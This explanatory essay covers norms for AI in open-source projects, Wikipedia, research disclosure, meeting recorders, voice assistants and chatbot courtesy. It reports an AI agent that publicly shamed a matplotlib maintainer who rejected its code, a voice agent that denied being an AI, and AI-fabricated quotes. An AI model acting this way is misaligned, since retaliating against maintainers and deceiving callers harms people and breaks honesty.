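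The improvement addressed an issue that matplotlib had set aside for beginners. Shambaugh explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that he had spent longer describing and measuring the problem than fixing it would have taken, so that a new programmer could learn by doing it. An agent took the task instead, so no beginner benefited from his preparation. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to accept from anyone. One reader replied that a human beginner would then have wasted their time too, and that Shambaugh could have avoided the quarrel by rejecting the code on its merits.

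About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, mostly from people who had read its post but not his. The agent published an apology but kept submitting code to other projects. In the week that followed, the news site Ars Technica withdrew an article about the affair because it contained quotations that AI had invented and attributed to Shambaugh, according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*.

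It isn't certain how far the agent acted alone. Activity data on The Shamblog, Shambaugh's site, show that the attack came eight hours into 59 hours of continuous work. No person could have typed for that long, but a person could still have ordered the attack. The owner later came forward anonymously and called the project a "social experiment". He denied requesting the post or reading it beforehand, and Shambaugh believes him. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, he had given the agent a personality file that called it a "scientific programming God" and told it not to stand down. He left it running for six days after the attack.

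The agent had used public shaming, an informal sanction, against the person enforcing a rule. Stenberg had also publicly shamed people who sent bad reports, with some effect, because at least some of them minded. The Ars Technica reporter apologised under his own name. Nobody could do much to MJ Rathbun's owner, whose name they didn't know, and an agent does not need a good reputation to open another account. A project that relies on human responsibility therefore needs to know that there is a human to hold responsible. The *Generative AI Contributions Policy* of The Carpentries, which teaches researchers to program, deals with this by refusing all contributions from agents. It also gives maintainers a ready-made reply, which makes it easier to say no.

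### How Wikipedia made a deletion rule

Each language edition of Wikipedia makes its own rules. On the English one, anybody can propose a rule. Editors usually discuss an important proposal on a public page for about 30 days, giving their reasons for supporting or opposing it. An experienced editor who took no part then reads the discussion and decides whether it has produced a consensus. The reasons are supposed to count for more than the number of votes, and other editors can challenge the decision.

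Wikipedia editors began discussing AI text soon after ChatGPT appeared, and in 2023 they tried to agree on a general policy. They failed, partly because people who wanted a rule disagreed about what it should cover. Some editors preferred to rely on the existing rules, which already required accurate text with reliable sources. In December 2023 a few editors started a project to find and repair bad AI text, and its members gradually compiled a list of its typical signs. Princeton researchers estimated that about 5% of the new English articles created in August 2024 contained a significant amount of AI writing.

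Removing such an article was slow. Editors normally discuss a deletion for at least seven days, and each participant may have to check the sources. Under a quicker procedure called speedy deletion, one administrator can remove a page without discussion. Because other editors have no say, they accept a new ground for speedy deletion only if people can apply it objectively, almost everyone would agree that the pages should be deleted, such pages arrive often, and no existing ground covers them.

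The ground for deletion that Wikipedia editors adopted in August 2025 covers pages that AI produced and no human reviewed. AI authorship alone would have failed the test of objectivity, for the same reasons that detectors failed in schools. The rule relies on evidence that a reasonable reviewer would have removed, such as text addressed to the chatbot's user ("Here is your Wikipedia article on") or references that can't be real, such as a book with a mathematically invalid identification number. An editor can check either in a minute or two, about as long as the page took to make.

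The rule catches only careless people, since anyone can delete the chatbot's greeting. In November 2025 editors adopted a short guideline against using AI to write new articles from scratch. Some complained that it was vague and didn't cover AI text added to existing articles. In March 2026, with about forty in favour and two against, editors replaced it with a rule that prohibits using AI to generate or rewrite article text. They may still use AI to suggest minor corrections to their own writing and to help translate articles, if they check the result. Under the new guideline, style alone isn't enough to justify penalising anyone, because some people naturally write like a chatbot.

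Such a large majority would have been surprising in 2023. More than two years of cleaning up AI text had probably changed some minds, and the narrower rules had worked, so editors could build on them. The people who voted also do the checking. They had already shown that they could resist a product they disliked, a power Twitter's users did not have over the retweet button. In June 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, suspended a trial of AI-written summaries after editors protested.

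### What researchers disclose

Scientific publishers decided early that authors should disclose AI use and that AI can't be an author. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) found that 35 of 65 leading computer science conferences had a policy on disclosing AI use. Of these, 29 borrowed closely from the rules of four large societies. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), for instance, requires authors to disclose AI-generated content fully, and to disclose when in doubt. The societies have made only minor changes to their rules since 2023, and none specifies what details a disclosure should contain.

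The study, published in August, compared these rules with researchers' opinions and with what authors actually write. In a survey, 109 computer scientists rated 21 uses of AI from 1 (no need to disclose) to 5 (always necessary). The average rating was 2.95, near the middle of the scale, but respondents disagreed widely. Ratings rose by about half a point when AI did most of the work under loose supervision, and fell by nearly as much when the author did most of it and checked the rest.

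The researchers then used an AI model to extract 13,867 disclosure statements from papers submitted to the ICLR 2026 conference and papers accepted by the EMNLP 2025 conference. About 64% of the ICLR papers and 40% of the EMNLP papers had a statement.

| Use of AI | Rated need to disclose | Share of ICLR statements | Share of EMNLP statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating synthetic data | 4.02 | 2.1% | 2.5% |
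| Translating a paper | 3.31 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Writing or editing code | 2.96 | 16.1% | 23.3% |
| Editing a paper for readability | below 2.5 | 96.5% | 81.4% |

Authors mostly disclose the uses of AI that readers care least about, but this doesn't prove that they hide the rest. Far more people use AI to polish English than to invent data. If only 2% of authors had generated data with AI and all of them had disclosed it, the table would look the same. Measuring concealment would require knowing what the authors had actually done.

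In the survey, 71% of researchers expected authors to take responsibility for AI-assisted work, but authors did so in only 23% of ICLR disclosure statements and 2% of EMNLP ones. Nearly half the ICLR statements listed things the authors had not used AI for, which was the detail readers wanted least. EMNLP let authors disclose in a checklist, while ICLR encouraged a separate section in the paper, which may explain why ICLR authors wrote longer statements and accepted responsibility more often.

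An identical three-paragraph disclosure appeared in 95 ICLR submissions by different authors. It contained everything readers had asked for, including a promise of full responsibility, and an AI detector classified it as AI-written. Mohapatra and Pruthi suggest that some disclosures are "performative", made to satisfy the rule and not to inform anybody. They recommend a standard template, with disclosure mandatory for tasks such as proposing hypotheses and optional for polishing text. A template would at least make authors name the tasks, but it would also make an empty statement easier to copy.

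### What the remedies cost honest contributors

A ban on AI is hardest on the people who obey it. QEMU rejects a good fix from a careful programmer who says that AI helped, but accepts the same fix from someone who keeps quiet about it. Wikipedia softened its ban by allowing editors to use AI for corrections and translation, which matter especially to people writing in a second language. Reviewers still have to decide whether an editor has gone beyond those exceptions, so they save less time than they would expect to under a total ban.

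In research, as in personal messages, AI labels can reveal that a writer needed help with their English. Mohapatra and Pruthi worry that reviewers would hold this against authors, and propose hiding disclosures of AI translation until the reviews are finished. Their survey respondents did not want translation exempted from disclosure, since an AI can change a paper's meaning without the author noticing.

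Making people responsible for their contributions adds little work for experts, who would check their code anyway. Beginners find it harder to promise that they understand every line. Numba sensibly advises them to start with small changes that they can fully explain, but this steers them towards the easy tasks that an agent can do in seconds, as happened at matplotlib. Responsibility also doesn't limit volume, since curl could have received the same ten reports a day with a conscientious person behind each one.

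Only limits on submissions directly control their number, but they also restrict people who have done nothing wrong. Since October, curl has allowed each contributor only two open code submissions at a time, whether or not they use AI, so somebody with three good fixes has to wait to submit the third (Stenberg, 2026, *Daniel's week*). In October 2025 arXiv, the website where most computer scientists post their papers, stopped accepting computer science survey articles and opinion papers unless a journal or conference had already accepted them. Established researchers can usually meet that condition, but an unknown researcher with a useful survey may struggle to.

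A fee would partly replace the effort that AI removed from reporting bugs. A reader of Brockmeier's article suggested that reporters pay $10 and get $20 back if the bug is real. If only confirmed security flaws counted, reporters would lose an average of $7 per report at curl's 2026 confirmation rate of about 15%. People who reported ordinary bugs, which made up about 43% of curl's reports for much of this year, would then lose their $10 even though they had helped. Stenberg considered a refundable fee in 2025 but thought it too hostile for a project that wants to be open to everyone.

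## AI assistants that record, speak and act for their users

When an AI assistant joins a meeting or telephones a restaurant, it deals with people who didn't choose it and can't see its settings. Its maker has already decided whether it identifies itself as an AI, whose permission it asks for and when it ends a conversation. These defaults, which apply unless somebody changes them, start as one company's decisions. They become usage norms once people expect other companies' products to behave the same way and mind when they don't.

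### Note-takers in meetings

An AI note-taker records a meeting, transcribes it and sends its user a summary. Products such as Otter and Fireflies join video calls as an extra participant, with a name like "Ann's Notetaker". A user can connect the note-taker to a calendar so that it joins every meeting listed there, including those the user skips.

In August 2025 Justin Brewer, a Californian who had no Otter account, sued Otter over a Zoom call that its software had recorded. According to the complaint, Otter asks the host for permission to record but not the other participants, and may not even ask the host if they also use Otter. Brewer also accuses the company of training its speech software on recordings of people who never agreed to this. Otter's terms make account holders responsible for getting everyone's permission, much as Meta makes the wearers of its camera glasses responsible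 for using them lawfully.

People on a call can at least see from the bot's name in the list of participants that something is recording. Many find the extra name intrusive, and some makers have removed it. Granola, a rival product, records the sound from the user's own computer, so nobody else on the call sees any sign of it. OpenAI added a recording mode to ChatGPT in 2025 that works the same way, and it advises users to get consent. These products make meetings less cluttered by removing the only notice other people had. Following Marx's rule against secret recording then depends entirely on the user telling the others.

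### What recording laws require

American federal law lets people record a conversation if one participant consents, and that participant can be the person recording. About a dozen states, including California, require everyone's consent when the conversation is confidential. When a call includes people in several states, following the strictest rule is safest. California lets people who were recorded illegally sue for $5,000 per violation. Someone who secretly recorded a weekly call with eight colleagues for ten weeks could in theory face claims of $400,000.

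European rules are stricter. In Germany, recording a private conversation without permission is a crime that can lead to three years in prison. Under the EU's data protection law, an employer must tell staff about a recording and have a lawful reason for it. Staff consent is rarely a sufficient reason, because employees may not feel free to refuse.

American companies have long played a message saying that they may record a call, and courts have often treated callers who stay on the line as having consented. It is less clear whether a bot's name in a list of participants counts as a warning. Lawyers also disagree about whether a note-taking company is a participant's tool, like a tape recorder, or an outsider listening in. In 2025 a federal judge in California let a case against Google go ahead over software that transcribed customers' calls to companies such as Verizon. The judge reasoned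 that Google might count as an outsider if it could use the calls for its own purposes, whether or not it did. If other courts agree, a note-taking company's data policy could determine whether its customers are breaking the law.

### Asking a meeting for permission

Etiquette writers have settled on a rule faster than the courts have. In *Workplace AI Etiquette*, Song (2026) quotes the psychologist Tessa West, who considers automatically recording people without their consent a major breach of privacy. Coaches recommend asking at the start of a meeting whether anyone minds being recorded, and leaving the AI note-taker out of brainstorming sessions and sensitive discussions, where people stop offering ideas if software records every remark.

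The question is polite but hard to answer honestly. When a manager asks eight people "do you mind?", a junior employee who does mind has to object aloud, in front of everyone, to something the manager plainly wants. If several people mind but stay silent, each may wrongly conclude that the others don't, which is known as pluralistic ignorance. Asking in the invitation, and letting people reply to the organiser alone, would get more honest answers.

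Some professions have issued formal guidance. The New York City Bar Association advised lawyers in 2025 to get a client's consent before using AI to record a conversation, even though New York law requires only one party's agreement. Employers commonly approve one AI note-taker and forbid the others, mainly to keep confidential talk away from outside companies. Such a rule protects the employer's secrets but does little for a guest who would prefer not to be recorded.

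At present, the organiser can remove a visible bot and the employer can ban a product, but a guest who objects can usually only leave or ask for the recording to stop. Meeting software could give guests more say. Microsoft Teams has a setting that keeps participants in a recorded meeting from speaking or showing their video until they agree to the recording. The setting is off by default, and it applies only to recordings made with Teams itself, so a participant could use Granola without triggering it.

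### Duplex and the voice that said "mm-hmm"

On 8 May 2018, at Google's annual developer conference, chief executive Sundar Pichai played a recording of Google's assistant telephoning a hair salon. The system, called Duplex, booked an appointment in a natural voice, with an "um" and an "mm-hmm" in the right places. The woman who answered gave no sign of knowing that she was talking to software, and the audience cheered.

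Critics outside the hall objected to the deception. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci called it "horrifying" that the software added hesitations to fool the person on the other end. Two days after the demonstration, Google promised to build disclosure into the product. When it let journalists try Duplex that June, the voice first said that it was Google's automated booking service and that it would record the call.

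Ridicule and anger worked on Google in two days, though they had failed against Canter and Siegel, the lawyers who advertised on Usenet. Google cared what journalists and researchers thought, had not yet released the product, and could meet the objection by adding a sentence to say that the caller was a machine. It also had little to lose by disclosing this, because a restaurant that wants customers has a reason to take a booking from a machine.

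In a field experiment published in 2019, Xueming Luo and colleagues studied sales calls to more than 6,200 customers. Software that didn't identify itself sold as much as skilled staff and four times as much as inexperienced staff. When it said at the start that it was a machine, purchases fell by almost 80%. A company selling by telephone therefore has a strong reason not to disclose that the caller is a machine, as a colleague does with an AI-written email, and better synthetic voices make this easier to hide. In June 2024 Wired reported that a voice agent made by the start-up Bland AI would claim to be human if told to, and in some tests denied being an AI without any such instruction.

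Google's current service telephones local businesses across the United States to ask about prices and appointments, and it still opens by saying that the call is automated and comes from Google. A business that objects can refuse the calls in its Google profile, though it has to find the setting first, and Google decides which options the setting offers.

Makers of the underlying models also pass the rule on by contract. OpenAI requires developers who use its voice models to make it clear to people that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which covers everything built on its Claude models, prohibits bots that claim to be human. It also requires any consumer chatbot or agent that communicates with outsiders to disclose that it is AI, either at the start of each session or in the product's interface. A line of small print might be enough on a website,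 but someone answering a telephone sees no interface, so the AI has to disclose this aloud.

### Which disclosure laws are in force

California passed its bot disclosure law in September 2018, soon after the argument over Duplex, but its sponsors had been thinking of fake social media accounts and the 2016 election rather than assistants that phone hair salons. The Electronic Frontier Foundation objected to an early draft because it might have forced people wrongly accused of being bots to reveal who they were. The final version is narrow. Four American and European rules now apply.

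| Rule | In force since | What it requires | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's bot law | July 2019 | Nobody may use a bot online to deceive people about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote | Telephone calls, and bots used for other purposes |
| US Federal Communications Commission ruling on AI voices | February 2024 | Callers need prior consent to use an AI voice in calls to homes and mobiles | Most calls to business lines; the voice need not say it is AI |
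| California's companion chatbot law | January 2026 | Companion chatbots must disclose that they are AI if a reasonable person could take them for human | Ordinary customer service bots |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | August 2026 | Makers must design AI systems so that people know they are dealing with one, from the first contact at the latest | Cases where this is obvious |

The European rule is the broadest of the four and the only one that governs defaults directly, because it binds the maker and applies whatever the system is used for. A company that breaches it can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A 2026 amendment postponed the act's rules for high-risk systems but left this duty unchanged.

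The exception for obvious cases may weaken the law as AI calls become more common. The act judges what is obvious from the point of view of a reasonably well-informed and observant person. As AI voices improve, fewer calls will be recognizable as AI by their sound. But as companies put AI on more of their telephone lines, people may come to assume that any unfamiliar voice is a machine, and a company could then argue that it had no need to tell them.

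Having an assistant say that it is an AI is still the clearest case of a maker's default becoming a public norm. Google adopted the practice under pressure, other companies wrote it into their contracts, and the EU made it compulsory. Wired's report on Bland AI was news because by then readers expected an AI to disclose that it was one. The norm is strongest among companies that have a reputation or a large turnover to lose. Fraudsters who clone voices have neither, so disclosure laws have little effect on them, just as the American spam law had little effect on criminal spammers.

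### Saying "please" to a machine

People have no legal duty to be courteous in return, but many are. In the 1990s the Stanford researcher Clifford Nass and his colleagues tested whether people are polite to computers. Participants took a lesson and a test on a computer, which then displayed praise for its own teaching. They answered questions about its performance on the same computer, on another one across the room, or on paper.

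Participants who evaluated the computer on that same computer gave it higher marks, much as someone might praise a friend who asks, "How was my speech?" They were experienced computer users, chosen because they would know better, and they firmly denied being polite to a machine. The effect also appeared with a text-only version. When Evelien Heyselaar repeated the experiment with desktop computers in a study published in 2023, she did not find the effect. She suggested that people treat a technology socially only while it is new to them. If so, a chatbot would be a better test than a desktop computer, though its fluent answers give people other reasons to treat it socially.

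Surveys suggest that courtesy towards chatbots is common. In *70% of Brits say please or thank you when speaking to AI*, Moore (2026) reports the newest British figure, from November, and adds that some people apologise. In July 2025, Ipsos (2025) asked 1,807 British adults how often they used polite language with chatbots and virtual assistants, and 67% said always or sometimes, while 14% said never. The two results are close, but the questions differ too much to show a trend.

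Much of the variation in survey results elsewhere comes from how the questions are worded. KTVZ's *Americans, Danes and Swedes are the least polite to AI, survey finds* describes a 2025 YouGov survey of more than 12,000 AI users in 17 countries, of whom 43% regularly said "please" or "thank you". Scripps News' *Most office workers say please and thank you to AI* describes a poll of American office workers commissioned by TripleTen, a company that sells technology courses. In that poll, 86% said they use the words, though only 27% said them every time, and 64% thought it important to show AI common courtesy.

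*Don't get irrit-AI-ted* (Cawley, 2026) reports that a third of American chatbot users have sworn at or insulted a chatbot. Nobody else sees people swear at a chatbot or thank it, so informal sanctions have little effect on either habit. People are probably polite to chatbots mostly because chatbots reply in sentences, so they carry over their manners from conversation. TechRadar's *Are you polite to ChatGPT?* reports that, of the Americans who said they were always polite to AI, 82% did it because it was nice and the other 18% did it in case of an AI uprising.

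### Whether courtesy is worth the trouble

Some users believe that politeness gets better answers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* (2026) summarises two studies that disagree, and neither is a good reason for anyone to change their manners. In the first, with tasks in English, Chinese and Japanese, impolite wording often lowered performance, but extra courtesy didn't reliably raise it. In the second, ChatGPT-4o answered 84.8% of 50 multiple-choice questions correctly with the rudest prompts and 80.8% with the most polite, a difference of two questions on a model that is now old.

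Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in April 2025 that users' politeness had also added "tens of millions of dollars" to the company's electricity costs, though he seemed to be half joking. In September 2026 a draft British government guide advised civil servants not to send chatbots needless messages such as "thank you" after an answer, according to InternetUA's *Не дякуйте ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian report. The advice is aimed at separate messages, each of which makes the software produce another reply, while a "please" inside a request adds only one word. Like the telephone companies that wanted short calls, the government is teaching a rule to save capacity, but its staff pay nothing if they break it.

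The stronger arguments are about how people treat each other. One respondent in the office survey did not want to "train myself to be rude even to a robot", in case it carried over. Cahn and Schneier (2024), in *Don’t Talk to People Like They’re Chatbots*, also fear that somebody who talks to chatbots all day may start to talk to colleagues the same way, because chatbots work best with clipped, exact commands that would be appallingly rude to an office assistant. They admit that nobody knows whether this will affect one user in a billion or a large share of them.

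Cahn and Schneier also worry about the opposite habit, being polite to AI. They had found themselves typing "please" to ChatGPT, and they argue that each courtesy makes the product seem more human. A user may come to treat it as a friend, when it is a company's system that can collect what the user confides and might one day be used to sell them things. On this view, the risk of misplaced trust grows with the company's interest in keeping users attached.

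Ross (2026), in *Should Students Be Polite to AI?*, has to choose between these worries when teaching. Ross, who trains teachers to use AI, stopped typing "please" in private to save time and electricity, but still types it when showing students how to write a prompt, because students copy their teachers. Ross doubts that schools should punish rudeness to a chatbot, since rules against insults normally protect people, and enforcing them for software would teach students to equate software with people. Ross wants teachers to be courteous and to explain why, so that students don't think it is for the sake of the chatbot's feelings.

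There is a little evidence on how far such habits carry over. In a study published in 2021, University of Washington researchers had an animated character teach 22 children to say "bungo" when they wanted it to speak faster. Most of the children then tried the word on a parent, but few used it with a researcher they had just met. Children evidently take habits from machines into conversation, but they also notice whom they are talking to. However, using a playful word with a parent is very different from showing contempt for a colleague, and the study did not follow the children over years.

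Nass's participants were polite to the computer while insisting that there was nobody there to be polite to, so courtesy alone does not show that a user is confused. But they spent only an hour in a laboratory, and the finding may not apply to people who talk every night for months with a companion that remembers their birthday.

Early smart speakers responded to shouted orders as readily as polite ones, and parents complained that this taught children to bark commands. Their complaints led to changes in spring 2018, when Amazon announced a feature that thanked children for saying "please" and Google announced its own version, "Pretty Please", at the conference where it demonstrated Duplex. Both companies made the feature optional, so adults who didn't want a speaker teaching them manners could avoid it.

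### A company's rule against cruelty to its models

In autumn 2026 Anthropic went further and made a rule about how customers treat the product. Its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), published on 8 October, lists abuse of models among the subjects of the revision. Since 12 November the policy has prohibited "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". The sentence comes at the end of a list of cruel conduct toward people, such as bullying, sharing intimate pictures without consent and encouraging suicide.

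The rule is narrower than the others in that list. It covers extreme and repeated cruelty "with no discernible purpose", according to Anthropic's announcement, which Ross quotes. It exempts ordinary frustration, arguing back, dark fiction and tests of the model, so it is unlikely to affect the third of Americans who have sworn at a chatbot. According to EconoTimes, Claude's main response will still be to end the conversation, which some models have been able to do as a last resort since August 2025. The user can immediately start another. The policy also lets Anthropic warn people, limit their use or close their accounts.

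Anthropic says it is uncertain whether its models have moral status, meaning that their interests matter for their own sake. The argument for banning pointless cruelty to Claude is precautionary. If Claude has interests, the ban prevents harm, and if it has none, users lose almost nothing. People who doubt that software can suffer may still accept the ban to protect users' own habits, much as many people would stop a child from torturing a realistic toy.

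Opponents can object that the rule implies an answer to a question the company calls open. Listing cruelty to software alongside the bullying of people encourages users to see them as the same kind of wrong. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, since a chatbot that seems to be somebody may be easier to sell. Others ridiculed the rule. In *Anthropic updates policies to outlaw "abusing" its imaginary friends*, the A.V. Club joked that the company was outraged by a chatbot typing "Ow".

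It is too early to call this a norm. Few customers read a usage policy, and the conduct takes place in private, where no bystander can disapprove. The company also decides what counts as "sustained" or "needless". But users will notice if a conversation closes on them, and they will learn from it that somebody thought the behaviour was wrong. If other makers copied the feature and people came to find it natural, the default could become an expectation without anyone having debated it.

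Most customers can contest the policy only by complaining, mocking it or using another product. But the policy allows Anthropic to agree on different restrictions with certain government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate. Though this provision concerns government work rather than insults, it shows that some customers can negotiate a maker's rules before accepting them.

### Conventions among the assistants themselves

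Assistants increasingly deal with one another, and may then settle on habits that no maker chose. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) tested this with the naming game in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (published in Science Advances in 2025). They used 24 copies of one language model at a time and paired two at random for each encounter. Each copy in the pair picked a "name" from ten letters of the alphabet. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each copy could see its last five encounters, but the instructions did not mention a group.

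Every group settled on a single letter. Three of the four models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did so by about the fifteenth round, and the oldest model took longer. Groups of 200 also settled on one letter.

The winning letters were less random than in the simple naming game. Given only Q and M, copies of the model Llama 3.1 first chose each about half the time, but a preference appeared once they had a history. A copy that had played M while its partner played Q, then Q while its partner played M, failed both times and chose M next in 85% of cases. Without a preference, a copy with the reverse history would have chosen Q just as often, but it did so in only 45% of cases. By the third encounter M led by 56% to 44%, and each success reinforced its lead. Testing the copies one at a time, without a history, would have shown no preference.

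Ashery and colleagues then added committed copies, which always used the rival letter. The share needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2% (one copy in a group of 48) to 67% (16 in a group of 24), depending on the model and on which letter the group had settled on. Llama 3.1 groups that started with the letter they tended to choose less abandoned it without any committed copies. The figure of about 25% from the 2018 experiment with people therefore does not carry over to these models, whose hidden preferences mattered more than the number of committed copies.

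The experiment shows that language models can form conventions without being told to, and that models that look safe individually can form a biased group. It is weak evidence about agents at work, because each group consisted of identical copies of one model from 2023 or 2024, with short memories and only points at stake. An agent that books hotels or reviews code follows its user's instructions and its maker's rules, meets agents built on other models, and may gain by breaking a convention. Ashery and colleagues say that mixed groups, realistic networks and conventions with moral content still need testing.

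The finding about hidden preferences deserves the most attention, because a few companies supply the models behind most assistants. If many copies of one model arrange meetings or negotiate prices with each other, a slight leaning in that model could become common practice, though its maker never chose it as a default. People outside the company would have trouble noticing, and they would have no policy to complain about. Ashery and colleagues recommend testing models in groups as well as singly, which only the makers and a few researchers can now do on a large scale.

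The number of agents is also a poor guide to the number of parties involved. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, soon had 1.5 million registered agents, but the security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled them, an average of almost ninety each. One person could create a committed minority on such a network in an afternoon.
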